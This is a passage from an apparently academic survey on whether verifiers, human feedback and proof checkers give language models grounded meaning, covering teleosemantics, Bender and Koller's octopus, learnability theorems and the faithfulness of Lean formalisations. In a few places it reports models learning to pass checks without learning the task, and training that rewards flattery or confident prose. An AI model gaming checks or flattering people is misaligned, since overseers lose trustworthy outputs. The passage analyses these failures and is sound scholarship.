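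Proof checkers raise a difficulty about the first condition, because numbers don't cause anything. The only causes of a checker's verdict are the symbols in the proof and the rules the checker applies to them. A cautious conclusion would be that the model acquires states that represent which formulas follow from which. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem willing to go further, since they accept that a network can represent an Othello position, even though a position that exists only in a list of moves is also abstract.

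Proof checkers also have an advantage with logical words such as "and", whose whole meaning may be exactly the inferences that the checkers reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière say a model that has learned those inferences might represent the words as meaningfully as anything could.

This view may seem to attribute meaning too readily. In a comment on a blog post where Coelho Mollo and Millière restate their argument, Wojciech Kryszak observes that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until the controllers' internal states guide successful behaviour. Defenders of teleosemantics can accept the comparison, since they already attribute content to single cells in the visual cortex without crediting the cells with understanding.

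### "Be correct" or "be accepted"

A model can acquire functions other than getting its answers accepted, even though training rewards acceptance. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, but the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping is how hearts contributed to survival. Likewise, the function of a model's state depends on how it helped to get answers accepted. If it helped by making them correct, then making answers correct is part of its function.

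This view has a problem when a state could have helped in two ways that always succeeded together. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the example of a toad snapping at flies. Toads with a certain perceptual state caught more flies, and the paper concludes that the state represents small, dark, moving objects. But one could equally say that it represents flies, or food. These mostly coincided in the toad's surroundings, so it is hard to see how the toad's evolutionary history could decide between them.

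The same problem arises with the two tests for the second largest distinct value in a list, [1,2,3] and [9,4]. Suppose that training uses only lists in which no value repeats. A state that leads the model to take the second-to-last element of the sorted list then earns the same reward as one that leads it to take the second largest distinct value. If the model later returns 5 for [5,5,3], the task setter calls this an error. But the feedback doesn't establish that the model has failed by a standard of its own, because that standard could just as well be "second from the end". Once [5,5,3] is among the training tests, the shortcut no longer earns full reward. Training then tends to favour states that respond to distinct values, and returning 5 becomes a failure of those states to perform their function.

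Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss general worries about whether content is determinate because they treat theories of content as scientific explanations, which don't have to settle every philosophical puzzle about what a toad sees. This reply is reasonable for the toad but less convincing for a model trained on a partial verifier, because the model's two candidate contents give different answers on a list that a user might type in.

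A model's states can still have meaning when the check has a gap. Suppose a mathematician formalises a conjecture badly, so that its assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker will accept a proof that derives the conclusion this way. If this happens often in training, the model may develop a state that detects contradictory assumptions. That state carries information about the formulas and can be right or wrong about them, so it would meet the second condition just as a genuine mathematical insight does. However, it would be grounded in the formulas as written rather than in the problem the mathematician wanted solved.

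Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that a model's contents may be partly "alien", because the model may track features of the world that matter for reward without dividing the world up as people do. Their argument, if it succeeds, therefore shows only that feedback can make a model's states about something. Showing that those states are about the task would also require showing that the check rewarded success at the task and not something that usually accompanied it, since some trained models learn to pass the check without learning the task.

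### The judges between the model and the world

Human feedback is connected to the world through the judges' beliefs. If most judges think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will reject answers that say otherwise, and training would favour an internal state that tracks their belief over one that tracks the fact. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, which examines the claim from within teleosemantics, concludes more generally that a pretrained model's internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world.

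The uranium example shows that information can pass through other people, which is the first condition. It doesn't answer this objection, which is about the second condition, namely which fact explains why training kept the state. That depends largely on how the judges work. A judge who marks from memory rewards agreement with that memory. But a judge who looks up the answer or runs the experiment will sometimes reward an answer that seemed wrong at first, and then the fact explains the reward better than the judge's earlier belief does. Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplified case avoids this difficulty by assuming that judges rank answers only by their truth.

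Many systems add a reward model, which learns from a sample of human comparisons and then scores new answers in the judges' place. This extra step doesn't by itself break the connection, but for answers no judge saw, the reward model's score alone determines what training reinforces. If the reward model gives confident prose higher scores, states that produce confident prose will persist even where a careful judge would have objected. Direct preference optimisation, the method in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, avoids this step by training on the comparisons themselves.

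*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings, so nothing guarantees that a model stays connected to the world. Teleosemantics doesn't require such a guarantee, because it holds that a state's meaning depends on what the state was in fact selected for. Still, the argument rules out any blanket claim that human feedback grounds a model in the truth, since a company that rewarded flattery would produce states whose function was to flatter.

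The objection about human belief applies less to automatic checks than to human judges. A proof checker's verdict on a given proof doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the theorem. But the objection still applies to the earlier step, in which a person or another program chose the theorem and wrote it down formally, and an error there affects every reward that follows.

Cojocariu rejects the approach more thoroughly, arguing that grounding comes from living organisms' encounters with a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but can't create it. On this view, better judges or checks wouldn't help. Facts about training won't settle the disagreement, because it is about what grounding is.

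### What pretraining may already supply

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a model's words may refer to things before feedback begins, which would leave less of their meaning for feedback to supply. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies the same tradition to AI. It explains that on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, "Paris" is about Paris because of the history of the name's use, so examining the speaker alone won't reveal what the name refers to.

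In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Lucy has had no contact with the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and her only belief about him is false. She can still refer to him because she picked up the name "Peano" from a community that used it for him. The strings in a model's training data also have histories of use, and Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

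Two replies accept much of this account of names but deny that it applies to the model. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Lucy may know almost nothing about Peano and still *intend* to refer to him, so externalism doesn't show that intentions are unnecessary. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's uses of names don't belong to the human chains of communication, but that its outputs can still be true or false because of what the system's designers intended.

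If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's sentence about Peano is true or false even without feedback. But a misprint in a newspaper can also turn a true sentence into a false one about a real person, and no part of the printing press has the function of representing that person accurately. Feedback could add internal states to the model that do have such a function. The historical account is about public words and the teleosemantic account is about internal states, so both could be correct.

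Teleosemantics can also lead to a much less favourable view of pretraining. Mallory (2026), in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, analyses a single algorithm for producing word vectors. Umeå University, announcing a talk by Mallory on the subject, identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, which dates from 2013. Mallory starts from the consumers of a representation, as Papineau does with the monkeys, and concludes that the vectors both describe and direct, much as an alarm call reports a leopard and also sends the listener up a tree. The vectors describe the contexts in which words appear, so the vector for "horse" would represent facts about the words found near "horse", not facts about animals.

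On that analysis, pretraining supplies content about language, and any content about the world would have to come from feedback. But Word2Vec is far simpler than a modern language model and has no fine-tuning stage. Mallory's method might give a different result if the consumers were later layers of a network whose success depends on whether a program runs. Othello-GPT suggests that even training on prediction can sometimes produce states that are about more than neighbouring words.

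Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers matches between a model's internal structure and the structure of things in the world. For instance, a model's internal arrangement of cities might match their arrangement on a map. Williams holds that such a match grounds content about the world only if the model exploits it in a way that explains success at some task, and that a system confined to text may not perform the right sort of tasks. Training on tasks whose results are checked could help meet that requirement, since whether a program runs or a robot lifts a cup isn't a fact about text alone.

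Other critics think that feedback comes too late in training, and changes the model too little, to give its outputs meaning. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) argues that tuning with feedback controls a model's output without greatly altering its internal representations, and notes that earlier GPT models showed similar abilities without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière quote a similar complaint from the philosopher Grindrod, who finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should make the difference between meaning and its absence. They answer that how impressive an output is has no bearing on whether it means anything, and that a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of success.

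That answer works better against Grindrod than against Schüle. If tuning barely changes a state, it is unclear whether training kept the state because it helped or only because it did no harm, and only the first would give it a function. The objection is also weaker against long training on automatic checks, which has changed what models can do far more than the early rounds of human feedback did.

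### Norms of use

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) denies that there is a grounding problem for feedback to solve. Gubelmann traces the symbol grounding problem to the computational theory of mind, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols, and argues that it arises for natural language only if one assumes questionable theories of meaning. On this view, meaning in ordinary language depends on whether the use of words follows the norms that govern speech, and words don't start out meaningless and then need to be connected to objects.

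On this account, human feedback would matter because judges who reward a model for answering the question asked, admitting ignorance or withdrawing a false statement hold it to some of the norms that people hold one another to. Meaning would no longer depend mainly on whether a reward also gives some internal state the function of tracking horses. A unit test would do less than human feedback, since it enforces one requirement on one piece of code and doesn't cover how the model should respond to someone who points out a mistake. A proof checker enforces valid inference, but it doesn't check whether the model proved what it was asked to prove.

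Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that following norms of speech amounts to what they call communicative grounding, and that people can agree perfectly on how to use a word that refers to nothing. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant holds that a language model represents a class of *appropriate* linguistic production, not the world, and that the model's makers construct this class. On this view, feedback in training would refine the makers' idea of a proper answer, and the makers would decide whether a proper answer must also be true.

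Even a model whose words refer may be unable to notice that it has made a mistake. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two ways of producing the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated instrument can produce it through a process in which standards and later checks expose errors. A language model working only from text can produce it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but the lead in that sample affects the reported result only when the instrument produces it.

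Reynolds distinguishes a verifier used in training from one that runs alongside the model. Training can pass on the effects of past corrections, but once it ends, a new fact about the task can't affect the output unless the model has some way to receive it. A model that can run its program and read the error message has one. Reynolds also predicts that feedback based on human preferences will make a model better at conversation before it makes the model's answers depend more on the facts.

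## The view that a verifier filters or corrects but gives no meaning

Many critics agree that a verifier makes a system more reliable, and some recommend verifiers for that reason, but they hold that all the meaning in the system comes from the people who wrote the training text, built the verifier and read the result. They reject even the teleosemantic argument that a verifier can help to produce meaning if its feedback shapes the model during training.

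### The octopus and the catapult machine

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, where the intent is about something outside language. They argue that text alone is not enough to learn this relation.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages over a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is so good at finding patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar-looking messages. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear"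 or "stick" with anything in the world, so it has no useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier replies had no meaning of their own and made sense only because A interpreted them.

Now suppose that engineers place a catapult simulator beside the octopus. The octopus enters a design, the simulator returns "works" or "fails", and the octopus sends A only the designs that work. A's catapults now fire. But the octopus still couldn't pick a coconut from a pile of objects, and if a design passes on the first attempt, the octopus sends the same message it would have sent without the simulator. The simulator's symbols also need an interpreter. Its variable "rope" refers to rope because an engineer tested some rope and entered the result. A sceptic can say that the simulator only removed bad messages, while the engineers and A supplied the meaning.

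This is a good argument against a verifier that only filters, but it is weaker when the octopus can learn from the verdicts. Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained only to predict strings, so their argument doesn't cover models that also train against automatic checks. They also allow meaning to concern abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and file systems.

In Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub without seeing what any program does, and somebody then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They say the model can't have learned this, because its training data contained no inputs and outputs. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for particular inputs.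 Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get "partial grounding" from the tests, provided its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

On that definition, training a model against tests supplies what the Java example lacked, because a computer runs the model's programs and the verdicts depend on their input-output behaviour, which Bender and Koller identify with a program's meaning. A developer still has to turn the verdicts into rewards, but doesn't have to interpret each program for the model. The catapult machine supplies less, because its verdicts come from a simulation, which matches the behaviour of real coconuts only as far as its builders got it right.

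### Content that people have already grounded

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) compares two routes from a question to claims about the world. In one, a person consults texts and interprets them; in the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. The people who wrote the texts had seen snow or visited Paris, or had learned about them from others who had, whereas the model has only the texts. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, because they use content that people have already grounded. Even the last step, from the string "Paris" to the claim that Paris is the capital of France, is taken by the reader.

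They define success by comparing sets of claims. For a question h, let P_human(h) be the claims that an ideal reader could draw from reliable content, and P_AI(h) the claims that a reader would draw from the model's output. The output is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), and any claim outside P_human(h) is a hallucination. If someone asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound even though it omits water, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is not. A refusal is always sound because it makes no claims.

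Floridi and colleagues recommend verification, along with better data and tools, to widen the range of questions on which a model is sound. Under their definition, a verifier that rejects "soil" removes a claim from P_AI(h), which can only make the condition easier to meet, but this does not connect the model to soil. Floridi and colleagues say that the outputs of tools such as search and code execution "are still content", which the model processes and a person interprets. They say the same of cameras and robots, since an image file represents a coffee cup and is not an experience of one.

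Such a filter also can't resolve an ambiguous request. Floridi and colleagues show that when the same prompt could come from people in different situations, the only safe claims are those that hold in all of them. A request to remove duplicates from [1,2,3,2,4] has two readings with different answers, so no single list is safe. A verifier that receives only the prompt and the answer can't determine which reading the user meant.

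The word "filter" fits discovery less well. When FunSearch found 512 points with no three on a line, no existing text contained that fact, so on a strict reading of the definition the claim was a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues could reply that an ideal reader may also consult the evaluator's result. But then the evaluator has added a claim to P_human(h), not just removed claims from P_AI(h).

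Whether people who hold this view think cameras and robots could ground a model's outputs depends on what they require for grounding. If grounding requires human-like experience, no verifier can supply it, however accurate its readings are. Coelho Mollo and Millière require only causal contact and a history of selection, which some robots might have. Floridi and colleagues themselves call it contentious whether a much richer connection between sensing and action could ground some future system.

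### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues from two premises that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. The first is that an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs about words. The second is that language models have no such intentions or beliefs.

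Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a bat used in sport, so they assume she means that. Yet most people would judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string could belong to countless possible languages and something has to settle which one is in use. The intentions they require are simple enough for a small child to have, since the speaker's thought about an animal only has to explain the choice of words.

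To support the second premise, they argue that a model's tokens often don't match whole words, that training teaches it only to predict tokens, and that it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. The last point is true only of the vector the model starts with. Later layers alter that vector according to the surrounding words, so the model can represent the two uses of "bat" differently. This removes one reason for denying that the model has intentions, though it doesn't show that it has them.

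If the first premise is right, checking a finished output can't give it meaning, because meaning depends on how the string was produced. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give a reason to doubt that the verifier's symbols have any meaning to pass on. An AND-gate is a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The ones and zeros could stand for true and false, or for lamps that are on and off, and nothing in the circuit determines which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this example to argue that following the rules for "and" isn't enough to mean "and", which also casts doubt on whether proof checkers have an advantage with logical words.

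The same reasoning applies to the plan checker VAL. If its domain file described crates in a warehouse instead of blocks, but kept the same preconditions and effects, its verdicts would be the same. VAL can show that a plan fits the formal model, but not that the model is about blocks.

Some defenders of meaningful outputs compare a language model to a photocopier. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the copier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the comparison works only if the process preserves meaning. They imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English but mean something very different. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same parameters as one trained on English, so its outputs don't depend on what the texts mean.

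Adding a proof checker to the training wouldn't change this, since it checks only the form of a proof, but adding a robot might. If the other community uses "cup" for saucers, and each model's training rewards a robot for carrying out "lift the cup" as its community understands it, the two models would receive different rewards for the same movements and learn different things. So a check on what happens in the world can make a model sensitive to a difference that can't be detected from text alone, although Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still ask whether the model had the right intentions.

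Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from language models. They argue that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text and give it "ersatz" meaning, often gaining true beliefs as a result. On this view, a verifier makes those beliefs more likely to be true.

### What a learner can recover from equality tests

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned the argument about unit tests into a mathematical question. They imagine a learner that can give an "assertion oracle" two expressions and a context (the text on either side), and the oracle reports whether the expressions have the same value there. The oracle's answers are like a programmer's assertion that x equals 3, except that the oracle is always right and will answer any such question.

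The learner may ask an oracle a finite number of questions about each expression and must then produce a representation of it. A second procedure, which can't consult the oracle, receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages can be "emulated" if one such pair of procedures works for every language in it.

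The positive result concerns "strongly transparent" languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic without variables is an example. To represent 2+2, the learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals 2+2. The first match is "4", and the learner records its position in the list. 3+1 leads to the same position, while 3+2 leads to a different one. The search always ends, because the learner will eventually reach the original expression, which equals itself. The learner can then tell whether any two expressions are equal by comparing their positions.

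The impossibility result uses languages based on Python, in which a short program defines a function that checks whether n < M. The number n is visible and varies between programs. M is a hidden constant of the language and may be any natural number or infinity. The second procedure must decide, for every n, whether the function's result has the same value as "True".

If M is infinite, the function always returns True. Suppose the learner tries various values of n up to 1,000, gets the answer "same" each time and stops. It would have received the same answers if M had been 1,001, so it produces the same representations in both languages. But when n is 1,001, the function returns True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001. The second procedure must therefore be wrong about one of the languages. Asking more questions doesn't help, because for any finite number of questions there is a finite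 M large enough to fit all the answers.

The languages in the second result let an expression's value depend on its context, which strong transparency forbids. But context alone doesn't make emulation impossible, and Merrill and colleagues also assume that the learner doesn't know M, that n has no upper limit and that a single error counts as failure. A learner that knew M could evaluate every program. If n were at most a million, about 20 questions would be enough, because the learner could keep halving the range in which M might lie. The theorem rules out certainty about unlimited cases from a finite number of examples, and a person limited to the same questions would fail too.

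The oracle resembles a test suite, since each question concerns one case. A tool such as Verus can sometimes prove a statement about all cases. If the learner could ask whether the function returns True for every n, a yes would show that M is infinite. After a no, it could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the function first returned False, which would reveal M. Emulation would then succeed. Merrill and colleagues leave other oracles to future work, but this one supports both sides of the argument. It shows that a verifier can provide information that no finite set of examples contains. However, the verifier could answer only if it already had access to M, so somebody must have built the language's semantics into it.

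Merrill and colleagues also consider text by people with different beliefs. Suppose the oracle marks two statements as agreeing whenever at least one author would think they do. Its answers then no longer determine whether the statements mean the same thing to all the authors, even if the learner can ask infinitely many questions. They suggest that this may be a natural way to model the large text collections that language models learn from. A verifier that applies a single specification avoids the problem, but a group of judges who disagree may not.

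*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tests the idea by training GPT-2 and RoBERTa-type models on expressions from an artificial logical language, without giving the expressions' values. The models could consistently compare and evaluate expressions when the language was strongly transparent. Removing only that property substantially reduced their performance.

A system can emulate meaning perfectly and still lack referential grounding. In the positive proof, the learner represents 2+2 by the position of another string in a list, so it can determine which expressions are equal but not what any of them stands for. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that if meaning is a connection to objects in the world, a system without grounding lacks it by definition. Their theorems concern whether such a system could behave as if it had that connection.

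### Larger systems and borrowed words

A common reply to Searle's Chinese Room was that the person inside doesn't understand Chinese but the whole room does. Someone could similarly say that the word "block" in a language model's output lacks a referent on its own but has one as part of a system that includes a verifier.

Floridi and colleagues answer that "iterating ungrounded steps does not yield grounding". Whether this is fair depends on how the verifier is connected to the task. If VAL's word "block" refers to blocks only because an engineer decided so, the larger system must either include the engineer or rely on the engineer's interpretation. Including the engineer makes it too easy to call the system grounded, since a printing press and its readers would also qualify. The case for grounding is stronger when the verifier runs a program or operates a robot arm, because part of the system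 is then in contact with what the task is about.

In Quigley and Maynard's audit, mechanisms that a system learned count as its own even if the rewards came from outside. Training with a verifier could therefore give a model mechanisms of its own, whereas VAL in a planning loop is still a program that people wrote.

The other reply accepts that the system borrows its meaning and points out that people do too. Mandelkern and Linzen use the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of someone who can't tell an elm from a beech. If that person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches. Part of the reason is that speakers defer to experts. If borrowed reference is good enough for people, a sceptic can't reject a model's words, or a verifier's, merely because somebody else connected them to the world.

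Mandelkern and Linzen contrast such speakers with ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out an English sentence. The trail means nothing, because the ants don't belong to a community that uses those words. So in their view, the main question is whether a language model belongs to one. They think its ordinary-looking use of language is some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

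Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing requires an intention. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so no longer refers to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general one to take part in a linguistic community, and that nobody has shown that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that such a general intention wouldn't determine which kind of bat a speaker meant.

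The disguised Blocksworld problems are a useful test of these positions. In those problems "attack" stands for picking up a block, so the English word's long history of referring to attacks gives the wrong referent. Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the prompt starts a new use of the word, which the model inherits. That seems reasonable, but the reference then depends on the people who wrote the prompt and the domain file, and VAL's approval of the plan contributes nothing to it.

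### Correction without meaning

Reynolds takes no side on whether a model's words refer, because a system can fail to notice a new mistake either way. Bender and Koller deny that their octopus's words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory-deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and hold that Izzy's words do refer. But if the world changes and nobody mentions it over the cable or on the screen, neither the octopus nor Izzy can correct what they say.

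Reynolds assesses what he calls an "arrangement", which is a model together with the records, tools, checkers and reviewers that can affect its output on a particular task. He doesn't let the arrangement extend to everyone who has ever contributed to it, since every chatbot would then get credit for the whole of human science. An output is *answerable* to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws. This influence may be indirect, as when a model learns from text that scientists had already corrected. An arrangement has *corrective control* only if it can detect and repair a fresh mismatch. That requires five things:

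- *Target access*: changes in the relevant facts reach the arrangement.
- *Detectability*: it can register a mismatch against some standard.
- *Independence*: the check doesn't merely repeat the generator's errors.
- *Attribution*: the signal is specific enough to guide a response.
- *Effective uptake*: the arrangement can use the signal to improve the output in time.

A thermometer with a separate drift monitor has the first four if the monitor raises accurate alerts, but it lacks the fifth if everyone ignores them. GPT-4 was in a similar position on disguised Blocksworld because it could rarely use VAL's error messages. The loop could still withhold faulty plans, so its output was answerable to the domain model, but it could do little to repair them.

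A verifier can also correct only the errors that its checks detect. A program meant to find the second largest distinct value may fail on lists with repeated numbers, but if no test contains such a list, the failure won't be detected or corrected. The same problem arises when a formal statement may not match the intended task. Corrections can be short-lived, too. If a user corrects a chatbot, the correction may last only until the conversation ends.

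Reynolds predicts that each new source of information or correction will help only with tasks that need it:

| Addition | Where it should help | What it should leave weak |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers and a vote | Consistency between answers | Facts that none of the answers had access to |
| Search of outside records | Recent or well-documented facts | Tasks that need observation or experiment |
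| Code execution and other tools | Tasks where the model calls the right tool and uses the result | Cases where the tests miss part of the task |
| Image input | Recognising what is in view | Precise measurement |
| Expert review | Work on which competent reviewers respond promptly | Work that they rarely see |

He proposes testing this with two sets of medical questions. Guidelines or hospital records contain the answers to the first set, while the second requires a current measurement or observation of a patient. Search should mainly help with the first set, and a measurement tool should help with questions that depend on a measurement. If search alone helped equally with both sets, that would count against his account.

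Another proposed test concerns how independent a checker's errors are of the model's. Suppose a model and two checkers each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. A checker that makes the same 20 mistakes as the model will catch none of them, while one that errs on 20 other questions will dispute all 20 of the model's mistakes and 20 of its correct answers. Reynolds predicts that when two checkers have the same information and accuracy, the one whose errors overlap less with the model's will be more useful for correction. He notes that Anthropic uses a separate classifier to block dangerous actions by its coding agent, but that nobody had measured whether giving the classifier more information made its errors more independent of the agent's.

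A simpler theory, that any addition helps to the extent that it supplies relevant information, could make the same predictions as Reynolds's account. To improve on it, his account would have to predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks more accurately, with both sets of predictions fixed in advance. If the simpler theory did equally well, he says, his account would lose its claim to predict new cases. Repeated failures in the separate tests would refute the whole account, provided that researchers had confirmed that each tool worked and that its results reached the model.

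Predictions must be fixed in advance because the five conditions make it easy to explain a failure afterwards. Saying that GPT-4 lacked effective uptake on disguised Blocksworld describes the result well, but nobody used the account to predict that result. So far, Reynolds has proposed these tests and checked the method of comparison on simulated data. He says this check can't show that the account is true of real systems.

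## Whether a formal specification says what was meant

Mathematics has some of the strictest verifiers, including proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is among the most widely used. If an answer passes Lean but doesn't address what the person meant to ask, the fault almost certainly lies in the formal statement of the question. Lean does not check whether a formal statement means the same thing as the informal one behind it, a property researchers call *faithfulness*.

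### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a statement: for all real numbers a, b and c, if a > b and b > c, then a > c.

Lean first checks that the statement is well formed. It would reject a claim that a number is greater than a triangle, because that comparison has no definition, but it would not reject the conclusion "c > a", which makes sense but is false. A statement that passes this check *compiles*, even with the word "sorry" in place of a proof.

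A short proof would then apply a theorem about the order of numbers from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, to the two assumptions. A small program called the kernel looks up that theorem and checks that it requires the assumptions a > b and b > c and that its result is exactly a > c. The kernel has checked the library theorem's own proof in the same way, and all these proofs ultimately depend on Lean's definitions and a few axioms. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. If the conclusion had been "c > a", the kernel would have rejected every attempt, assuming that it has no bugs and that the axioms don't contradict each other.

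An accepted proof therefore shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, which makes Lean sound relative to the specification. Human graders can't always settle whether a proof establishes its statement. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes tests of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Four of the five mathematicians who graded one of these proofs accepted it, but the fifth objected that an important step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without enough rigour. They debated the point and never agreed. Aletheia would have had to fill in that step for Lean to accept the proof.

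The kernel uses definitions as written, and some of them would surprise a newcomer. In Mathlib, dividing any number by zero gives zero. The statement "there is a natural number n such that 1/n = 0" can therefore be proved by taking n = 0. Someone who forgot to require that n be positive would get a correct proof of a statement they didn't intend.

### One theorem, three translations

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, start from a standard result, the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is one that is bounded and contains its own boundary, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. The theorem says that a function without jumps must reach its highest value somewhere on such a set. Mohammad and Sheikh give three Lean translations, which in words are:

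- *Version A.* If K is a compact, non-empty set of real numbers and f is continuous on K, then there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).
- *Version B.* The same, without the condition that K is non-empty.
- *Version C.* The same as A, except that the conclusion reads: for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

All three versions compile. Version B is false because the empty set is compact and contains no x. Version C is trivially true, since x can always be y itself, and has nothing to do with maximum values.

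Trying to prove version B would expose its error, because the empty set is a simple counterexample. Version C can be proved, so a system that kept every statement that compiled and had a proof would store it as the extreme value theorem, and later proofs might then rely on it.

Version B is the closest to the English sentence, which doesn't include the condition that the set must be non-empty. Mathematicians take that condition for granted, so a faithful translation has to add it. Version A also covers only sets of real numbers, while the sentence could apply to compact sets in many other spaces. Mohammad and Sheikh count Version A as faithful, which is reasonable for a course on real analysis but less so for a course on topology.

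An autoformaliser is a model that translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh drew a random sample of 400 outputs from a state-of-the-art autoformaliser, and people labelled the errors. They report that 19% of its formalisations of graduate-level analysis had drifted from the original meaning in at least one way. Four kinds of error accounted for 94% of the drift, including missing hypotheses and swapped quantifiers, the faults in versions B and C. The 19% figure comes from one system and one area of mathematics, so it is only a rough guide to error rates elsewhere.

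### Automatic judges of faithfulness

If programs could also check the translation, people would have little left to do. Mohammad and Sheikh propose testing a formal statement by its consequences. A language model reads the English sentence and writes "probes", which are statements that should or shouldn't follow from it. Another model translates the probes, and Lean tries to derive them from the formal statement. Too many mismatches suggest that the formal statement means something different from the English sentence.

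Their definition of faithfulness has a logical weakness. They count a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent, under Lean's axioms, to the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept. But any two theorems are provably equivalent, because each holds whether or not one assumes the other. In the extreme value theorem example, versions A and C are both theorems, so the trivial version C is also faithful by this definition. The method can separate them in practice because each query gets only 30 seconds, which is often too little for Lean's automatic tools to prove a probe without help from the candidate. With a much stronger prover, the method could no longer distinguish one true statement from another.

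Within those limits, Mohammad and Sheikh's method did well on their benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, many of which they had altered by fixed rules. It caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. A language model that simply judged each pair caught 63.3% at the same rate of false alarms, and checking whether the statement compiled caught 11.4%.

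Judges do better with a stronger model and worse with harder mathematics. For *MathAtlas*, a collection of material from 103 graduate textbooks, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) had people label 200 machine translations as faithful or not. The best judge, GPT-5.2 prompted with examples from the same collection, was correct on 86% of the definitions and 80% of the theorem statements. CriticLean, a specialised judge, scored 80% and 75%.

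Suppose a judge classified 80% of faithful statements and 80% of unfaithful ones correctly, and 19 of every 100 statements were unfaithful, as in the pilot study. It would accept about 65 of the 81 faithful statements and 4 of the 19 unfaithful ones. About 6% of the accepted statements would still be unfaithful, and the judge would have rejected 16 faithful ones. Such a judge would be useful for filtering training data, but not reliable enough to support a claim that a famous problem has been solved.

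Patel and colleagues also tested the translators, the best of which got 16.7% of definitions and 9.8% of theorem statements right. Scores were low mainly because most of the output didn't compile. They are also approximate, because CriticLean did the grading. The translators were open models, many of them small, so the results are little evidence of how well the strongest current systems would do.

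In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave a very strong model, GPT-6 Astra, 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, along with the textbook passages and Lean definitions needed to interpret them. The model had to link each phrase to the matching piece of Lean code and mark every mismatch. A translation counted as unfaithful if the model marked any mismatch.

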